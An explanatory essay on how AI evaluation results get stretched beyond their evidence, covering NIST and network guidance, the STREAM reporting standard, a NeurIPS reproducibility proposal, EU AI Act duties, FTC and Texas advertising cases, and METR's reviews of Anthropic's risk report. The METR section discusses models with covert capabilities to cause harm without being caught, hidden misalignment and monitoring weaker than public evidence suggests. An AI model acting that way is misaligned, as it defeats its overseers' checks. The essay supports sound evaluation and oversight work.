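The evidence is good enough if the most an action could lose, compared with the alternative, is below a limit set in advance. Suppose that releasing Assistant 2's app would be 5 units worse than delaying it, while delaying Assistant 1's app would be 1 unit worse than releasing it. With an API result of 2.0%, releasing could lead to a loss of 5 units, and delaying to a loss of at most 1. A developer willing to risk a loss of 1 unit, but not 5, has enough evidence to delay the release, although it still doesn't know the app's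 flag rate.

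## Who holds published claims to the evidence

Assistant A's developer could adopt a full scope label and strict evidence requirements, then drop both the day before a launch. Outsiders can make that harder. Government institutes publish advice, researchers propose reporting standards, independent reviewers examine developers' arguments, and regulators enforce the law. These groups set different requirements for claims, and only some of them can act against a company that ignores them.

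### Advice on qualified claims

In January 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, released a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft advises organisations to qualify their claims and not to extend benchmark results beyond their intended scope. A developer that followed this advice would publish Assistant A's 2.0% result with the test conditions and wouldn't claim from it that the assistant is "safe".

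No developer has to follow NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which describes adoption as voluntary. The comment period closed on March 31, and no final version appears to have followed. The NIST centre that wrote the draft has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI. In November it requested comments on another draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that AI gives people beyond what they could already do.

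The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) identifies two gaps in the draft. The draft's "Report Qualified Claims" practice addresses technical readers, although insurers and compliance staff also rely on evaluation results. The draft also lacks guidance on how often to repeat a test, so it doesn't help an insurer decide when to stop relying on Assistant A's March result.

Government purchasing could give voluntary advice more force. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, NIST and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for US agencies, plan to write guidelines and checklists for evaluating AI. The GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate AI systems it buys. An agency could use that right to test Assistant A in its own app, but the clause wouldn't by itself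 stop the seller from advertising a broader result to everyone else.

A second guide, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Published in July 2026, it asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they run a test, and to list anything the definition excludes. It explains that a precise definition "bounds the scope of the claims that can be made from the results". If Assistant A's tester defines the construct as refusing single English requests for harmful help, a later claim about privacy falls outside that scope.

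However, the guide excludes the interpretation of results. It explains how to draw the boundary, but not how to check whether a press release has crossed it. The guide also excludes refusal tests, tests of AI agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Assistant A's 400 requests are a refusal test, so the guide doesn't cover them.

Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, addresses some of these issues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the same network. The post, which is also only advisory, asks evaluators to state which uses a result is meant to inform and where it may not generalise. It also asks them to disclose any relationship with the developer, which readers could not learn from the score or its error bars.

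### What STREAM asks for

Reporting standards are more specific, because a reader can check a published report against them and mark what is missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Much of the standard also applies to other kinds of evaluation. Although it wasn't written for refusal tests like Assistant A's, comparing it with Assistant A's scope label shows what a full report would add.

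| Part of STREAM | Examples of what a report must include | Assistant A's label |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out; a sample item and response | Missing |
| Test construction and grading | The number of items; how the grader compares with people | Present |
| Elicitation | The exact version; the safeguards in place; how testers tried to get the model's best performance | Version present, safeguards missing |
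| Performance | Uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Present, except for other conditions |
| Baseline | How people perform on the same test, or why that comparison isn't suitable | Missing |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its evidence; what would prove it wrong; notable disagreements | Only the supported claim and its evidence |

The first row does the most to prevent scope creep. Suppose a developer announces before testing a model that a score below 30% would rule out a dangerous skill, and the model then scores 45%. The developer can still argue that the model is harmless, but readers will see that the developer has changed its standard.

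A model tested with its safety filters on may look incapable when the filters are only blocking its answers. The result then supports a claim about the filtered product, but not about what someone could do with the model after getting around the filters.

McCaslin and colleagues write that model reports often omit basic details about methods, and that some claim performance "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, that it had changed from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who didn't know exactly what had changed couldn't properly compare the score with others on ProtocolQA.

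These examples show that some reports have these gaps, but not what share do. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100. It covers much more than dangerous-capability tests, so 40% would be a poor estimate of how much of STREAM they meet.

STREAM assesses how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is. A developer could satisfy every item by describing a badly chosen test in full detail, though the report would then give an expert enough information to notice the bad choice. No law requires developers to use STREAM, so the pressure to follow it comes mainly from critics who can point out what a report omits.

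### A narrower claim as the price of secrecy

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls for a major machine-learning conference to enforce these standards. It argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety often come with the least evidence that outsiders can check. An ordinary image-recognition paper may publish its code and test data, while a claim that a model doesn't help people build weapons may come with only a paragraph of prose.

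Their proposal applies when a paper uses results to argue that a leading model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. If Assistant A were powerful enough to count as a leading model, the proposal would cover the claim "the flag rate is low enough for release" but not "the detector flagged 8 of 400 responses", which only describes a result.

Authors would list every such claim in an inventory and place each one in one of three tiers. For each claim, they would also state which version they tested, the environment, the surrounding components, and what remains uncertain.

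| Tier | Who can see the evidence | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the organisation | Background information, but not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release |

The restricted tier is the proposal's best idea. Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep test material secret, but those reasons don't make up for the missing evidence. Under this rule, a developer could still mention its private test, as long as the paper didn't use it to justify a release. Reviewers could ask for revisions, lower their assessment of a claim or, in cases of bad faith, reject the paper.

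The rule would apply only to papers submitted to the conference. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer the objection that companies could publish elsewhere by saying that companies value the legitimacy of peer review. That may be true of their research papers. But a conference can't ask for revisions to a system card, like the one where Anthropic published its figures for Fable 5.1, or to an announcement, like the one where Microsoft called DeBERTa a milestone toward general AI.

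### When a reviewer accepts the conclusion but not the argument

An outside reviewer can examine a company's own report, including parts the public can't see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument with eight main claims about misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without getting caught. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm.

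On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

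These judgements are compatible. Suppose, as a simplification, that a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one (*C*), is misaligned (*M*) and gets past the safeguards (*G*). Then

P(catastrophe) = P(*C*) × P(*M* and *G* | *C*).

If the chance that a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe is 1%, the chance that it causes one can't exceed 1%, even if the model is certainly misaligned and the safeguards certainly fail. A reviewer can therefore accept "the risk is low" while rejecting most of the evidence that the model is aligned and the safeguards work.

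The conclusion then depends on the capability estimate, which a new model can overturn. If the chance that the next model is capable enough is 60%, keeping the overall risk at 1% requires P(*M* and *G* | *C*) to be no more than about 1.7%. Supporting that number takes good evidence about alignment and safeguards, which is the part METR found inadequate. (The percentages are invented. METR's conclusion was a judgement, not the result of this formula.)

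A headline such as "Independent review confirms Anthropic's safeguards work" would therefore be scope creep, even though the reviewers agreed with the company's overall conclusion. An accurate summary has to include their reason for agreeing, because that reason determines how long the conclusion will remain valid.

METR had reached a similar judgment about Anthropic's February report, which concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A reviewer can thus influence a published claim without any legal power over it.

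A reviewer may agree with a section of a report on only one of the questions it raises. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who took "low risk" to mean "no warning threshold crossed" would miss that warning.

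The strength of such a review depends on what the company lets the reviewers see and publish. For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the result. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change any conclusions during the process. For the November review, METR saw extensive other non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. That right helps readers, who otherwise couldn't tell whether a passage had been removed.

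### Validity as a legal duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. Developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

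For Assistant A, *internal validity* would mean the 2.0% reflects the model's responses to the requests and not a fault in the test, such as leaked items or a broken detector. *External validity* would mean the result carries over to real conditions, which the tester hasn't shown for the app or long conversations. *Reproducibility* would mean someone else could repeat the test and get a similar result. External validity deals most directly with scope creep, because a test could meet the other two criteria and still have little to do with how people use the model.

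Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act applies to developers that don't sign. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The validity requirement applies to evaluations of systemic risk, which developers report mainly to the Commission's AI Office. It doesn't cover advertising in general, so a developer could give the office a careful report and still put "safe" on its website, a kind of claim that other laws cover.

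### Two advertised accuracy rates

Consumer-protection authorities check whether a company had evidence for its advertised claims. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff.

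| | Workado | Pieces Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The detector was 98% accurate | The software's "severe hallucination rate" was below 0.001%, or fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| Evidence | Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or tuned to classify only academic text effectively | The attorney general's investigation found the rates "likely inaccurate". The settlement didn't establish a corrected rate |
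| Outcome | Workado may not make claims about effectiveness unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC | When Pieces advertises a metric, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate its claims |

Workado's claim is a clear case of population mismatch. The company marketed the detector for text in general, including blog posts and other everyday writing, but a detector could do very well on academic papers and still fail on everyday writing. A customer who checked 100 texts would expect 2 mistakes at the advertised rate, but 47 at the rate from the independent test.

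An error rate as low as the one Pieces claimed takes a lot of evidence to establish. By the rule of three, establishing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent summaries with no severe hallucinations. If the reviewers caught only 80% of severe hallucinations, it would take about 375,000. A company can also lower the rate by counting fewer errors as severe, so it matters that Texas required a definition as well as a method of calculation.

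The two outcomes resemble tools that a careful tester might adopt voluntarily. The FTC's order legally requires Workado to have evidence before it makes a claim. Sellers of "hallucination-free" legal research tools, who had published no empirical evidence for that promise, would have struggled to meet such a standard. The Texas settlement works more like a scope label. It lets hospitals see what a rate counts, though they still have to judge whether the definition and method are good.

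Both companies settled, and Pieces denied wrongdoing, so neither case produced a court ruling on how to evaluate AI. The settlements' detailed duties bind only those two companies, although laws against deceptive advertising apply much more widely. Authorities tend to act after customers have relied on a claim. A precise number is also easier to challenge than a vague promise, so a company worried about enforcement might replace "98% accurate" with "highly reliable" instead of running a better test.

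### What the checks cost

A full record of a weapons-related AI evaluation could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers leave hazardous details out of a public report if an independent third party receives those details and adds a statement to the report. ISED similarly separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted institutions and the developer.

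These arrangements are better than publishing everything or asking readers to trust the developer, but readers must still trust whoever saw the evidence. Few people have the necessary expertise, and some of them have ties to the companies under review. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a confidential panel whose members would be excluded from cases involving anyone they had worked with in the past five years. This rule protects the panel's independence but further reduces the number of eligible reviewers. The panel's first trial would be limited to five papers per conference.

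A large developer can assign staff to run extra tests and fill in forms, but a university group or a nonprofit may have to give up part of the test itself. The network's guide suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70% to 80% of the items to adjust prompts and settings and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't report a score on items they have already tuned for. With only 400 items, that would leave 80 to 120 for the final score. If 2 of 100 responses were flagged, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6% to 7.0%, compared with 1.0% to 3.9% if 8 of 400 were flagged.

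The network acknowledges that it doesn't know which practices evaluators with limited resources should put first. A partial answer is to start with those that take little work, such as recording the model version, date, host and number of items. Labelling hundreds of responses by hand takes much more work, so a small evaluator that hasn't done it could say so. ISED's view that disclosure should be proportionate to a system's risk and impact also helps, because a test of rude jokes doesn't need the same documentation as a test of weapons advice. If both required equally extensive documentation, some independent testers might stop publishing, which would leave customers with only the developers' claims.

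ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming. A completed form can also look convincing when its contents don't support the claim. The invented submission in the NeurIPS proposal accidentally illustrates this. One entry describes a training method that "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. The entry includes a confidence interval and would qualify for the public tier despite this error.

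The imaginary paper's title goes further beyond its evidence. It credits refusal training with bringing the model below a danger threshold, but the scope statement describes a version with its refusals relaxed for testing. According to the statement, nobody estimated the judge's error rate or controlled for the model recognising the test. Every field is filled in, so a reviewer checking only for blanks would approve it, but comparing the statement with the title would give them reason to ask for a narrower title or another experiment.
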